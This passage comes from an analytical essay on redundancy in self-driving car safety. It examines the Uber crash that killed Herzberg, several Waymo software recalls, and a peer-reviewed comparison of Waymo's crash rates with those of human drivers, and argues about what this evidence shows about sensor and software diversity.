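Two different sensors had detected the pedestrian when the vehicle was about 100 metres from her. But the software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software also had no provision for pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing.

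The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were causing unnecessary hard braking, and it relied on the operator to react in the meantime. The operator was looking at a phone. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

At about 71 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 28 metres to stop, so full braking 1.5 seconds before impact would have been just enough to avoid the collision. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. Immediate full braking would then have reduced the impact speed to about 32 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

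The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radars could interfere with Volvo's because they used the same frequency, and the engineers had not settled which system would have priority in controlling the brakes. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

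That simulation is the best evidence from any accident for an independent second channel, but the manufacturer was simulating its own product, and the result depends on the movements it assumed. The factory system may also have used machine learning, so the simulation is stronger evidence for a separate channel than for a conventional one. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left the Volvo system on, which suggests the technical obstacle had been manageable.

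The crash is poor evidence for adding sensors or networks inside one system. Uber's car already had diverse sensors, and they worked. A vote among three classifiers might have settled on one label sooner, but the software needed only to detect something solid moving into the lane. Bansal and colleagues later made the same argument for their safety layer. The human channel also failed. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching automation that usually works.

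### Recalls that reach every car

Two recent recalls of Waymo's taxis each concerned one software error in more than a thousand cars.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars because they could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had begun investigating a year earlier, and the files list 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries. Waymo had already updated the whole fleet when it filed the recall. The collisions happened even though the cars had cameras, lidar and radar. The filing omits what each sensor recorded, but a thin chain covers few pixels, reflects few laser pulses and probably returns a weak radar echo. A chain may therefore be hard for all three sensors to detect, and such shared difficulty makes Littlewood and Miller's covariance positive.

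The second recall, in December 2025, covered 3,067 cars that might pass a stopped school bus while its lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about twenty violations, some of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Some of the cars slowed or stopped for the bus before driving on, so missed detection is an unlikely explanation for those cases. More sensors or better voting on obstacles would not have helped a car that detected the bus but applied the stopping rule incorrectly.

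An earlier recall shows this more clearly. In May 2024 a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. According to the recall report, the software had given the pole a low damage score, which is roughly an estimate of the harm from hitting it. Every car in the fleet used the same scoring.

Shared software also has an advantage, since one correction reaches the whole fleet within weeks, whereas human drivers must each learn the same lesson separately. For a redundancy argument, however, the whole fleet counts as one version, so its combined experience is good for revealing rare mistakes but cannot be used to outvote them.

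### Crash rates over 56.7 million miles

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in 2025, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They compared the crash rates of Waymo cars driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025 with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities.

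| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Crashes between vehicles at intersections, with any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Waymo's employees did the analysis, and a human benchmark always involves judgement, for example about how many minor crashes people never report. Serious crashes and airbag deployments are harder to overlook, and the reductions there are too large to be explained by modest errors in the benchmark. The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few such crashes. Waymo has since put results for more than 100 million miles on its website, but that page has not been peer reviewed.

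The comparison is strong evidence that the complete service is involved in fewer crashes than human drivers are in those cities, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from redundancy. Waymo's cars also obey speed limits, follow detailed maps, get remote advice when stuck and go only where the company sends them, and their driving is never impaired by alcohol. Even a single camera network with no backup might have fewer intersection crashes than the average human driver just by not running red lights. To isolate the contribution of lidar or of the second computer, Waymo would need a comparison fleet without that component. Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't isolate either contribution, because the two services differ in much more than their sensors.

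The mileage is also too small to assess the rarest outcomes, such as deaths. Americans suffer about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one death would be expected if average drivers covered 56.7 million miles. Even if no deaths occurred over that distance, it would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate.

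The evidence is even further from meeting certification targets. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, the taxis drove for 3.8 million hours. If they had had no dangerous perception failures in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is eight times the freight train's target and 800 times the aviation limit. The actual record is worse, as the incidents with gates and chains show.

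Developers could get closer to an answer by replaying drives they have already recorded with the lidar data removed, listing the people and objects that the remaining channels miss, and then doing the same with the camera data removed. The overlap between the two lists would directly measure shared errors on real roads, at least for objects that some channel detected. No developer appears to have published such a measurement.
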